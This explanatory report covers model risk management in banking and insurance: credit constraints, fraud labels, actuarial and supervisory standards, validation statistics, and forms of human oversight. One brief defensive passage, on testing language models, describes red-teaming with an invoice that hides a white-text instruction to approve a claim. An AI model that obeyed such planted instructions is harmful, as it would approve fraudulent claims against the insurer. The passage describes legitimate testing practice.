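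This is good evidence about constraints but weaker evidence about experts, because Koklev chose the directions himself from economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data. He did not ask credit officers, so the experiment can't show how often they would choose a wrong direction.

### Reasons a refused applicant can use

Constraints also help a lender explain its refusals. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 8%, and an applicant's predicted risk is 12%. An analyst changes one input at a time to see how much each affects the result. The applicant's risk would fall to 7% if she had no missed payments, but only to 11% if she had lived longer at her address. The missed payments are the main reason for the refusal, and she can do something about them.

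Without the constraint, the same exercise might suggest that she should have missed one more payment. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes monotonicity as generally protective because it keeps the reasons for a refusal coherent and stops a score from penalising a borrower who reduces her debts. But the paper, whose experiments use only synthetic data, warns that a monotone score can still treat groups unequally. A rule that more arrears never reduce risk does not help people whose arrears the lender recorded wrongly.

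A coherent reason for refusing credit may still be a bad one. The type of phone an applicant uses might predict default, and an analyst could report it as the main reason for a refusal. A credit officer who has to give this reason to a customer will probably ask the developers to remove it. It's better for her to see a list of likely reasons during development than to discover them while talking to a customer.

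### Exposure, claims practice and protected traits

Insurers have to measure how much risk they covered before they can learn from claims. If an insurer covers 100 cars for a full year and they produce ten claims, the rate is 0.1 claims per car-year. If it covers another 100 cars for only three months each and they also produce ten claims, it has covered 25 car-years and the rate is 0.4. A data scientist who counts customers will treat the two groups as equally risky. An underwriter will spot the error. The underwriter may also point out that a car that sits in a garage all week is less likely to crash than a taxi, so miles driven might be a better measure than time if the insurer can trust customers to report them.

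Past claims also reflect how the insurer handled them. Suppose the average repair costs £3,000 until July, when the insurer moves its customers to a cheaper network of garages and the average falls to £2,400. A model trained on the whole year, with equal numbers of claims in each half, will predict £2,700, which is 12.5% too high for next year. The repair bills don't show why the costs fell. The claims manager who signed the contract with the garages knows why, and whether the contract will end in December.

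Other inputs are troublesome because they stand in for a legally protected trait. Occupation can partly reveal sex, and a postcode can partly reveal ethnicity, so removing the protected trait from the data does not remove its influence. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets actuarial standards in the UK, gives a motor insurance example in its *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024), in which an actuary is considering a new source of data. She writes down how each item could affect claims and excludes those she judges would discriminate directly or indirectly. She then compares predicted with actual claims for different groups of customers, because an accurate total can conceal errors that cancel out. For example, if two groups of equal size cost £450 and £550 per customer, a model that predicts £500 for both gets the total right but overestimates claims for the first group and underestimates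 them for the second.

Asking for a causal explanation helps separate variables like mileage, which obviously has something to do with crashes, from those like a customer's email provider, which does not. But the test isn't very strict, because an inventive underwriter can explain almost any correlation after seeing it. Her explanation is more convincing if she has to give it before seeing the correlation, along with another prediction that the data could contradict.

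### A fraud model trained on referrals

Choosing the wrong label can undo this careful work. For example, an insurer has 100,000 past claims. Its handlers referred 2,000 of them to fraud investigators, who confirmed 500 as fraud. The developers need a column that shows which claims were fraudulent, and "referred" is the easiest to find because the claims software fills it in automatically.

Of the 2,000 positive examples in that column, 1,500 are claims that nobody confirmed as fraudulent. A model that reproduced the column perfectly would have learned which claims make handlers suspicious. It would flag all 2,000, and its developers could report perfect precision and recall, yet only a quarter of the flagged claims would be confirmed frauds.

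A claims expert would first ask what happened to the other 1,500. Suppose investigators cleared 900 and could not resolve 600.

| What happened to the claim | Number | Label if "referred" means fraud | Label a claims expert might choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators confirmed fraud | 500 | Fraud | Fraud |
| Investigators cleared the customer | 900 | Fraud | Honest |
| Investigators could not decide | 600 | Fraud | Unresolved |
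| Nobody investigated | 98,000 | Honest | Unknown |

The Norwegian insurer Fremtind draws similar distinctions. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) describes how Fremtind bases its labels on the final outcome of each investigation. The labels distinguish between suspicions that investigators disproved, strong suspicions without enough evidence to report, and cases with enough evidence.

The 98,000 uninvestigated claims are harder to deal with. If only 0.5% of them were fraudulent, 490 frauds would have gone undetected, almost as many as the investigators confirmed. Real insurers may know even less than this one. In the data behind *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020), fewer than 1% of claims a year went through a formal fraud investigation, and fewer than half of those investigations produced a known label.

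Using only confirmed fraud as the label would not remove the effect of the handlers' habits either. For example, a city's claims might be split equally between north and south, with fraud equally common in both. Handlers distrust the north, so they refer 1,600 claims from there and 400 from the south. Investigators confirm fraud in a quarter of each group, or 400 northern claims and 100 southern ones. All 500 fraud labels are correct, but a model trained with the remaining claims labelled as honest will estimate that fraud is four times as likely in northern claims.

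Analysts often introduce a related distortion by estimating fraud models on the claims that adjusters chose to investigate, then applying the models to every new claim. In the example above, 25% of investigated claims are confirmed frauds, while the true rate across all claims might be about 1%. The adjusters' choices measurably bias the model, even though the adjusters may be very good at picking suspicious claims. Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillen (2007), in *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims*, corrected the overestimate of fraud by estimating the decision to investigate and the presence of fraud together. They report results close to those from investigating claims at random, though somewhat unstable when they changed the inputs.

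A more direct remedy is to investigate some claims that look innocent. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes that insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest scores but give even the lowest-scoring ones a small chance of selection. Estimating the fraud rate precisely takes many investigations. If an insurer investigated 1,000 unreferred claims at random and found five frauds, the true rate among unreferred claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. A claims expert can make the investigations cheaper and less insulting to honest customers by deciding which claims can be checked with just a receipt or a phone call.

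She would also remove inputs that exist only because of a referral, such as the number of calls an investigator made. Otherwise the model will do very well in tests but be useless on new claims, because no investigator has made any calls yet. She can instead suggest signs that are present from the start, such as a receipt dated after the theft. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* formalizes the use of such signs in a "red flags" strategy, under which an insurer refers a claim to special investigators when certain indicators appear. In the paper's model, audits also deter fraud, so they are worth more than the money they recover.

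### What actuarial standards require

For actuaries, much of this is a professional duty. In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* has applied since October 2020 to modelling work where a user's reliance on the output would have a material effect. Under the standard, actuaries should understand a model's intended purpose and confirm that its structure, data and assumptions suit it. When they base assumptions on past experience, they should consider using experience "properly modified to reflect the circumstances being modeled". For example, the insurer with the new garages would have to adjust its old repair costs.

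She should also check whether assumptions that look reasonable individually are reasonable together. For example, five cautious assumptions that each inflate a cost by 5% will together inflate it by about 28% if their effects multiply.

The standard also covers reliance on other people's models and expertise. An actuary who relies on a vendor's model and cannot see how it works should try to gain a basic understanding of it, including its main strengths and limitations, and disclose how far she relied on it. When she relies on experts, she may consider whether they are expert in the field and whether other experts materially disagree. It is sensible to treat the claims manager the same way. If he says that seepage claims from old houses are usually exaggerated, the actuary can ask whether a second manager would agree and what their files show.

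The UK's general actuarial standard, TAS 100, is firmer on understanding. Actuaries "must ensure they understand the models" they use in technical work, and must identify any material bias. The FRC warns that someone who still cannot understand a machine learning model after analysing it may be unable to comply. Its guidance, which is persuasive but not binding, gives the example of an actuary choosing among five pricing models. She recommends the fourth most accurate because it is as easy to explain as the insurer's existing model and slightly better at predicting claims. The example shows how the models rank but not how far apart they are, so a reader cannot tell how much accuracy she gave up.

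The FRC also suggests that actuaries should understand the conditions in which a model performs reliably, including the products, customers and markets it suits. Experts can use this knowledge to set limits on the model's use. For instance, a repair cost model trained on data from ordinary years will probably underestimate bills after a major flood, when builders are in short supply. A claims manager can specify in advance that automatic settlement should stop once flood claims from one area pass a certain number.

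Neither standard covers everyone who builds a system. A data scientist who is not an actuary, for example, can choose the fraud label without having any of these duties.

### Software written by AI agents

Someone also has to turn these decisions into software, and banks can now give much of that work to AI agents. Suppose a credit officer asks for a rule that refuses anyone more than 90 days in arrears. An agent writes code that treats a blank arrears field as zero, and its tests pass because they make the same assumption. But the officer knows that the field is blank for every customer who came from a bank her employer bought in 2019, and that some of them are a year behind. A programmer who didn't know this could read the code carefully and still miss the error.

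In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (June 2026), Richard Kang of the technology company DoiT International proposes matching the amount of human review to what the code does. He argues that reviewing everything would use up the time that agents save, while reviewing nothing would leave a bank unable to show its regulator that anyone was in charge. He assigns each coding task to one of three tiers based on whether it affects a function for which regulators expect human oversight, how close it is to customers, whether the bank can reverse it, and how sensitive the data is.

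| Tier | Example at a bank | What people do | Evidence the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the credit approval threshold | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then authorise release | Tests, security scans, reviewer's identity, signed authorisation, reasons and changes |
| 2 | Updating the transfer screen in a banking app | Authorise release after the agent has written and tested the code | Tests, security scans, reviewer's identity and signed authorisation |
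| 3 | Adding a field to an internal log | Monitor afterwards and step in if something goes wrong | Tests, security scans and monitoring records |

The agent that writes the code may never approve its own release. Code can move to a lighter review tier after at least 20 clean releases in a row if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of changes and the second line of defence agrees. One weakness is that a reviewer who approves everything helps the code qualify for less review. Kang's partial answer is to track how long reviewers take and how often they change anything.

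The sorting procedure has a more basic flaw. Kang intends uncertain cases to go to Tier 1, the strictest tier, along with internal code that directly feeds a function such as credit approval. But the procedure sends all remaining customer-facing code to Tier 2 before running those checks. An internal tool that directly feeds credit approval therefore gets Tier 1 review, while a customer-facing tool that does the same gets only Tier 2. This contradicts the paper's claim that greater risk never leads to less oversight. The bank could fix it by running the two checks first. People who know lending would still need to list the sensitive functions, because the procedure would not catch a confident mistake in that list.

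Kang estimates that his system would preserve between 84% and 97% of the speed of unsupervised agents. For his central estimate of 91%, he assumes that 70% of tasks fall in Tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% fall in Tier 2 at 85%, and 10% fall in Tier 1 at 55%. These assumptions are not based on data from a working deployment. The figure would be very different for a bank where half the code touches credit decisions.

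*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) reports data from Zafin, a Canadian maker of pricing software for banks, which used its product AIOS to change its own software. AIOS limits each AI agent's permissions, records its actions and lets people review the request, the plan and the result. Each request began with a product manager describing the desired outcome in the customer's terms, which is one practical way to bring in domain expertise before any code is written.

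The October 2026 study covers 49 requests. Staff estimated that AIOS reduced the effort by 53% overall, with a 38% reduction on a complex pricing system and 76% on a simpler application for negotiating deals. People intervened 2.9 times per request on average.

All six authors work for Zafin, so the vendor was studying its own product. The savings are measured against developers' estimates of how long the work would have taken without AIOS. Team leaders checked those estimates, but nobody did the same tasks with and without AIOS. The authors did not measure the quality of the code or how easy it would be to maintain, and they accept that their results do not establish cause and effect.

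The figure of 2.9 interventions per request, or roughly 140 across the 49 requests, is also hard to interpret because Daya and colleagues count clarifications of an instruction together with corrections of the agent. If most were corrections, the reviewers were preventing a lot of bad code, but Zafin might have saved time by writing clearer requests if most were clarifications.

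## Independent testing and effective challenge

A developer who has spent four months on a default model is badly placed to look for reasons to scrap it, so banks rely on effective challenge from people who did not build it. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued as SR Letter 11-7, made this a guiding principle and said that it depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence".

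Suppose a validator suspects that a lender's model underestimates the risk of lending to self-employed borrowers. She needs the competence to confirm it, including enough statistics to test the idea and enough knowledge of lending to realise that a tax return describes last year's income. She needs an incentive to pursue it, and she won't have one if her bonus depends on how many models she clears each quarter. She also needs influence, so that the head of lending cannot launch the model without answering her concern.

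These conditions can conflict. The people who know most about a model are usually the ones who built it, and a credit officer who moves to the validation team brings her friendships in the lending department as well as her knowledge. As a compromise, SR 11-7 allowed developers and users to do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and carried out further checks.

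An outsider can judge the effectiveness of challenge partly by whether it leads to changes. If a bank's validators have reviewed 40 models without getting any of them altered, restricted or delayed, weak challenge is a more likely explanation than exceptionally good developers.

### How validation differs from the developers' own tests

Developers cannot find a mistake in their own label by testing the model against it, and their results also tend to overstate the model's performance. Suppose they build 50 equally good versions, and chance alone makes the AUC scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The developers will submit the version with the highest score, which will overstate its true AUC by about 0.02. A validator can avoid this overstatement by testing the model on loans the bank made after the developers had finished.

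Both SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement divide validation into three parts, one of which is an assessment of conceptual soundness, or whether the design suits the purpose. The validator asks, for example, why the developers counted a loan as bad once it was ninety days overdue and how they treated refused applicants. The validator may also build a simpler model for comparison. If a regression with six inputs predicts defaults as well as a neural network with 300, the developers should explain why the network needs the additional inputs.

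Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. It can also test experts' judgment. If a credit officer insisted on adding two percentage points to the predicted default risk of every restaurant, the restaurants' later defaults will help show whether she was right. The drawback is that a lender has to wait a year to check a one-year prediction.

After launch, validators monitor the model for drift and for staff using it for new purposes. For example, staff may use a model built for car loans to price motorhome loans because it is the closest one available.

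### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2. Its cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. The OCC issued the same text with its Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

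The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* loosens much of the earlier guidance but keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. Banks should still validate models they buy from vendors, and internal audit still evaluates the whole process without repeating the validators' work.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those the agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
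| Models | Quantitative methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Only complex ones, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, method and changes warrant |
| Validators | Generally staff who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | People independent enough to be objective, with more weight on the rigour of the review than on the organisation chart |
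| Directors and senior managers | Directors keep model risk within their tolerance, and senior managers learn of serious limitations | No mention of either |
| A bank that does not comply | Supervisors expect consistency with the guidance | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

The last row makes less difference than it seems to, because supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or behave in an unsafe or unsound way. But they would usually have to wait for a more serious problem than a missing validation report.

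SR 26-2 also allows a bank to use a model before validation in some circumstances, such as an urgent business need, if it gives more attention to the model's limitations and adds suitable controls. For example, a lender might cap the number of loans the model can approve. This is reasonable in an emergency, but sales managers may claim urgency too often.

There is a good case for dropping the annual review, because validators who recheck a low-risk model, such as one that forecasts demand for office supplies, have less time for the models that approve mortgages. The OCC had already told small community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. However, SR 11-7 described validation as an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. Banks are also least likely to validate their models voluntarily at those times.

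SR 26-2 replaces "incentives" with "independence" in the definition of effective challenge. A validator can be completely independent of the developers and still have no reason to look hard for faults. SR 26-2 does mention misaligned incentives elsewhere, as an example of a conflict of interest, but a bank that reads only the definition could satisfy it with such a validator.

The agencies excluded generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain covered. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the speed of change makes definitive guidance impractical but does not excuse banks from managing the risks. An opinion article in American Banker (2026) objects that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves.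 Both points are fair. The agencies ask banks to apply their ordinary risk management to whatever the guidance does not cover, which mainly helps banks that already know how to test a language model.

The agencies also planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI, but they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework for these types of AI, under which uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation.

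### The UK's SS1/23

The UK has stayed closer to the 2011 approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, brought its supervisory statement SS1/23 into effect in May 2024. The statement's five principles cover identifying and rating models, governing them, developing and using them, validating them independently, and limiting the harm when they perform badly. In April 2026, a guide from the vendor GLACIS still listed the statement among the key frameworks for AI in UK finance (Braidwood, 2026).

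SS1/23 expects each bank to make a named senior manager accountable for its whole approach to model risk. Validators can then appeal to that manager if the head of lending ignores them. SR 26-2 asks only for clear roles and accountability.

The two regimes also define a model differently. Under SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative, while SR 26-2 covers only systems that produce quantitative estimates. A program that summarises loan files could therefore count as a model at a bank in London, but SR 26-2 would not cover it at a bank in New York even if the guidance did not exclude generative AI. SS1/23 applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It leaves out many smaller lenders and all insurers, so neither regime covers the home insurer's claims summariser.

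### When 130 borrowers default instead of 100

A lender's model gives each of 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. The validator expects 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 defaults, but 130 occur. If the defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation is

√(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9

The gap of 30 is about three standard deviations. A result this high would occur by chance only about once in 500 years, so the validator has good reason to investigate.

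Portfolio size matters a lot here. If the lender had made 500 loans and 13 borrowers had defaulted instead of the expected ten, the excess would still be 30%, but it would be less than one standard deviation, so the validator could not tell it from bad luck.

The assumption that defaults are independent matters just as much, and it is usually false. When a factory closes, many of its workers fall behind on their loans together. Suppose the true default rate is 1.5% in good years and 2.5% in bad ones, and half of all years are bad. The average is still 2%, but the lender should expect 125 defaults in a bad year. The standard deviation of the yearly total rises to about 27, so 130 defaults are only 1.1 standard deviations above the average.

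Whether the model failed depends on what the lender used it for. If the lender meant the 2% as an average over many years, the model may be fine. If the lender used the 2% to decide how much money to set aside for this year's losses, it set aside too little.

Suppose 4,000 of the loans came through branches and 1,000 through brokers, all with the same predicted risk. The calculation also cannot identify what caused the 130 defaults, because a downturn, a change in lending policy or bad data could each produce that number.

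| Cause | Branch defaults (80 expected) | Broker defaults (20 expected) | What a credit officer finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downturn | 104 | 26 | Borrowers have lost jobs or hours, and other lenders have the same problem | Raise predicted risk for everyone while the downturn lasts |
| Change in lending policy | 82 | 48 | Since March, the lender has accepted broker applications without payslips | Ask for payslips again, or model broker loans separately |
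| Bad data | 110 | 20 | Thirty branch customers paid on time into an account that the new software doesn't read | Correct the records and leave the model alone |

Real cases are rarely this neat, and two causes may operate together. The credit officer would start by reading the files of borrowers who defaulted and phoning some of them. Any who have been paying on time will tell her so. She may also remember the decision about payslips because she argued against it, while the validator sees only a column headed "income" that looks the same before and after March.

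The officer's suspicion about the brokers is most useful if she voices it before anyone divides up the data. A validator who tests 20 groups of loans at the usual 5% significance threshold will probably find at least one that looks unusual by chance. If the officer has already named the brokers, 48 defaults among their loans where the model predicted 20 is much stronger evidence.

If the validator skipped all this and multiplied every prediction by 1.3, the total would be correct, but the predictions for each group could still be wrong. If the missing payslips were the cause, the model would predict a 2.6% default rate for everyone, while branch borrowers default at about 2% and broker borrowers at 4.8%. The lender would overcharge its branch customers and still lose money on the brokers' loans.

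### When approval rates differ between groups

A validator may also check whether a model treats groups of applicants differently. Suppose a US lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. Testers often use the four-fifths benchmark, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Here the approval rate for Black applicants would have to reach 48% to meet the benchmark. Federal agencies published it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring, and it is not a legal test for lending.

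The ratio does not account for sample size. With 20 applicants in each group, the lender would have approved 12 from one group and nine from the other, a gap that chance could easily explain. With 1,000 in each, the same approval rates would differ by more than six standard deviations.

The ratio of approval rates can also be falsely reassuring. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio is 0.94, comfortably above 0.8. But applicants in the second group are four times as likely to be refused (8% compared with 2%).

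To find out why the rates differ, the validator can compare predicted and actual defaults within each group. If the model predicts a 3% default rate for both groups' borrowers and only 2% of the second group default, it overestimates that group's risk. She can also look for an alternative model that narrows the gap. For example, removing the time an applicant has lived at an address might change the approval rates to 59% and 49%, a ratio of 0.83, and lower the AUC only from 0.800 to 0.798. A credit officer can help judge whether that input is worth keeping. In the US, lenders generally may not ask applicants for non-mortgage credit about their race, so testers often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors.

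US law has two relevant concepts of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group when the rule lacks sufficient business justification or a less harmful rule would serve the same purpose. Disparate treatment remains illegal, but the federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact in lending. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority, and that July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for it. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in credit.

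In its April 2026 bulletin, the OCC also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance.

A lender that stopped testing for disparate impact because federal examiners had stopped asking about it would be taking a considerable legal risk. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and an executive order cannot overturn that ruling. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest after alleging, among other things, that it had failed to test its AI underwriting for disparate impact.

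### Testing language models

Outcomes analysis doesn't work for a language model's summaries, so people who know the business have to write the tests and grade the results.

At the home insurer whose software described a burst pipe as gradual seepage, a claims handler could prepare 200 test files and list the facts that each summary must contain. She might include a repairer's report that blames seepage on the first page but a burst pipe on the last, after the repairer has lifted the floor. A developer without claims experience might not think of that case. The insurer should keep some of the files from the developers so that they can't adjust the system until it passes them. It should also rerun the test whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

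A system can get a perfect score on this test and still make many errors in use. Even if the handler drew the 200 files at random from ordinary claims, a system that fails on 1.5% of files would pass all of them about one time in 20. At 100,000 claims a year, that rate means 1,500 bad summaries. Language models can also give different answers to the same file, and a single run has a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears in one run out of ten. Testers should therefore run each file several times.

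Marking is harder than it looks, because experts disagree. Suppose two handlers each mark the same 100 summaries. Both accept 82 and both reject six. Each also rejects six that the other accepts, so they agree on 88%. But they would agree on about 79% even if each had handed out the same number of rejections at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.88 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.43

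A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Because the handlers disagree on some cases, the failure rate is 6% if both have to object and 18% if one objection is enough. An insurer choosing between two products with failure rates two percentage points apart first has to decide what counts as a failure.

When the two handlers disagree, it is better to ask for their reasons than to add a third handler and take a vote. One of them may be rejecting summaries that omit the date of the leak because she used to handle disputes about late claims, where the date decides the outcome. A majority could outvote her and still be wrong. If her reasons are good, the marking rules should be changed.

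An insurer may use a second language model to grade thousands of claim summaries written by the first. Claims handlers should then grade a random sample of the same summaries themselves, because both models may make the same mistake, such as classifying a burst pipe as seepage.

Testers should also try to make the system fail, a practice known as red teaming. A fraud investigator might send in an invoice with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to approve the claim. Testers can also run AI agents in a copy of the claims system with no real money in it and see what the agents try to do.

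If 30 of 50 such attacks succeed, the insurer has learned 30 ways its system can fail. To estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use, the insurer needs a random sample of ordinary claims. It can't use the 60% figure from the attacks, because few customers write in white text.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing

Tests on prepared files cannot fully show how customers will behave. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) therefore runs AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems in real conditions with support from the regulator and technical help from a company called Advai. Ed Towers, head of the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, calls it "a structured but flexible space" in a blog post (Towers, 2026).

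The FCA consulted on live testing before starting it and received 67 responses, according to its *AI Live Testing* (2025). Respondents supported the proposal but worried about data quality and how little vendors disclose about their models. They also suggested that the FCA give more help with validation, scenario testing and bias, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each.

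The first group of firms began live testing in October 2025. Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* names seven participants, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the home insurance business Homeprotect. The systems tested included tools to help customers resolve debts, make spending decisions and get financial advice, and software for handling complaints. The FCA examines the firms' governance, live monitoring and evaluation methods.

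Eight more firms started in April 2026, including Barclays, Lloyds, UBS and the credit reference agency Experian. Their trials involve real customers and cover uses such as investment guidance, credit score information, money laundering checks and payments by AI agents, according to Retail Banker International (2026). The FCA expects this work to finish by the end of 2026.

It has not yet published separate results for either group, and its evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027. The examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published on 19 October 2026 probably reflect some of the lessons. *Law & AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins republished by LawFuel, identifies their three main subjects: the treatment of consumers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance"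 on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warning that the regulator has detected failings at more than 200 firms. Only 15 firms have taken part in Live Testing, so most of those cases must have come from elsewhere. The participants applied to join, so they are probably more confident in their systems than the average firm.

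The FCA has the influence that effective challenge requires, and Advai adds to its competence. The FCA's incentives are mixed, because it has a duty to protect consumers but also wants firms to adopt AI, and Towers presents trust as integral to faster adoption. The most useful figure in next year's evaluation would be the number of serious faults that Live Testing found after firms' own validators had approved the systems.

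## Forms of human oversight in operation

When a validated system goes live, its business owner has to decide how people will oversee it each day. In its June 2026 consultation, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) listed six common forms of oversight.

Under human-in-the-loop oversight, a person approves each output before it is used or carried out. The FSB suggests this form where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, a person monitors the system and can intervene, but does not approve each output. For example, a chatbot might answer routine questions by itself and alert staff when a customer sounds frustrated. Under human-in-command oversight, people decide whether the firm uses the system, how much autonomy it has and within what limits it operates.

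A firm can add the other three forms to any of these. "AI-in-the-loop" is the FSB's name for software that monitors a system and alerts the people in charge. A kill switch lets people halt the system or restrict what it can do. Contestability lets a customer appeal a result, such as a refused loan, to a person.

The easiest way to tell the forms apart is to ask what happens on a day when the overseer does nothing.

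| Form | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves or rejects each output | The loan or payment waits |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watches the system and steps in when necessary | The system carries on |
| Human-in-command | Sets the system's purpose, autonomy and limits | A new system never starts, and an existing one keeps its old limits |
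| AI-in-the-loop | Responds to alerts from monitoring software | The system carries on, unless the software can pause it |
| Kill switch | Halts or restricts the system | The system carries on |
| Contestability | Reconsiders a result when a customer appeals | The result stands |

AI-in-the-loop usually works more like human-on-the-loop than human-in-the-loop, so its name is misleading. Actions go ahead without human approval, and people mainly review the ones the software flags.

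### Borderline cases

A claims handler checks 200 of the 10,000 claims her insurer settles each day. If those 200 wait for her approval, she is in the loop for them. Nobody is in the loop for the other 9,800, so the insurer can't truthfully tell its customers that a person approves every claim.

She may still be on the loop for the rest, depending on how she can act on what she learns. Suppose she notices that the system misreads one repairer's reports. If she can pause every claim involving that repairer, she is overseeing even the claims she has not seen. If she can only mention the problem in a monthly summary, after the payments and refusals have gone out, she is doing quality control, which may improve next month's decisions but gives her no control over this month's.

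A lender might instead give a credit officer an hour to object to each automated loan before the money is sent. If her objection holds the payment, she is on the loop, because the loans she ignores go through. She is only an adviser if it goes to a manager who reads it the following week, as was the claims handler who could only add a note about the burst pipe.

A loan officer who has the power to stop loans may still provide little oversight. If 60 loans arrive in an hour, she has one minute for each, and many will go through only because she ran out of time.

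A person may also approve a rule instead of an individual decision. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a case study in which people approve every rule before deployment. The magazine classes this as the most hands-on of the six forms, which is correct if the rule is the output people want to check. But a single fraud rule can block thousands of payments that nobody reviews, and for those payments the person who approved the rule is closer to a "human in command" than a "human in the loop". A firm that reports a "human in the loop" should therefore specify what the human approves.

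### Choosing a form

The Financial Stability Board advises firms to match oversight to the materiality of an AI use (how much it matters to the firm) and to its risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Firms should also consider technical feasibility, cost and the law, which sometimes requires a person to review a decision.

The consequences of a mistake largely determine whether checking every output is worth the money. Suppose a reviewer costs £25 an hour, so a five-minute check costs about £2. If 2% of the system's decisions are wrong and she corrects half of them, each check prevents an average of 0.01 mistakes. If a mistake costs £150, the check saves £1.50 on average, which is less than it costs, but the saving rises to £150 if a mistake costs £15,000, as it might when an insurer wrongly refuses to replace a flooded kitchen. This calculation leaves out the correct decisions she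 wrongly changes and the distress of a family without a kitchen.

How easily a decision can be reversed can matter more than the sum involved, although it is not on the FSB's list for human oversight. A bank can lift a mistaken block on a card in a minute, but it may never recover a transfer to a fraudster. It therefore makes sense for a person to approve large, unusual transfers in advance and to review blocked cards when customers complain. Reversing a decision does not always undo its effects. If a lender overturns a mortgage refusal after three weeks, the seller may already have accepted another offer.

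Greater autonomy makes it harder to list in advance what could go wrong. A validator can study how a credit default model's numerical estimates tend to be wrong, but an agent chooses its own steps, so it can make mistakes that nobody thought to look for. The FSB recommends human-in-command oversight for highly autonomous systems, and The Asian Banker explains that reviewing each of their decisions does not scale.

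Some systems make too many decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one. A trading algorithm may place thousands of orders before a person could review one. The FSB cites algorithmic trading as a case for a kill switch that shuts the system down completely.

Explainability affects how long a review takes. If a credit officer can see that the system refused an applicant because of three missed payments, she can check the payment record in a minute. If she sees only a score, she must either assess the application from scratch or trust the score. The FSB includes more human oversight among the controls that can compensate for an opaque model. This will help only if the reviewers have enough time and their own sources of information. Otherwise, more people will be approving scores they don't understand. The FSB also advises, more usefully, that if such controls cannot reduce the risk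 to a level the firm accepts, it should consider a more explainable model, or one without AI, even if the replacement performs worse.

Most firms will need several forms of oversight at once. The home insurer could let its system make small payments while a handler watches, require a handler's approval for every refusal over £1,000, and allow any customer to appeal. The executive in charge of claims would set those limits.

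The FSB suggests that firms define triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. For example, if more than 3% of the payments in a weekly sample are wrong, handlers would have to approve all payments until the rate falls. It is better to set this threshold before the system goes live, because a manager who has just had a bad month will be tempted to justify a higher one.

### The cost of reviewing 10,000 decisions a day

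Suppose a bank's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take

10,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 833 hours

If reviewers work seven hours a day, the bank needs about 119 of them each weekday. If each works 220 of the year's 260 weekdays, because of holidays and illness, the bank has to employ about 141.

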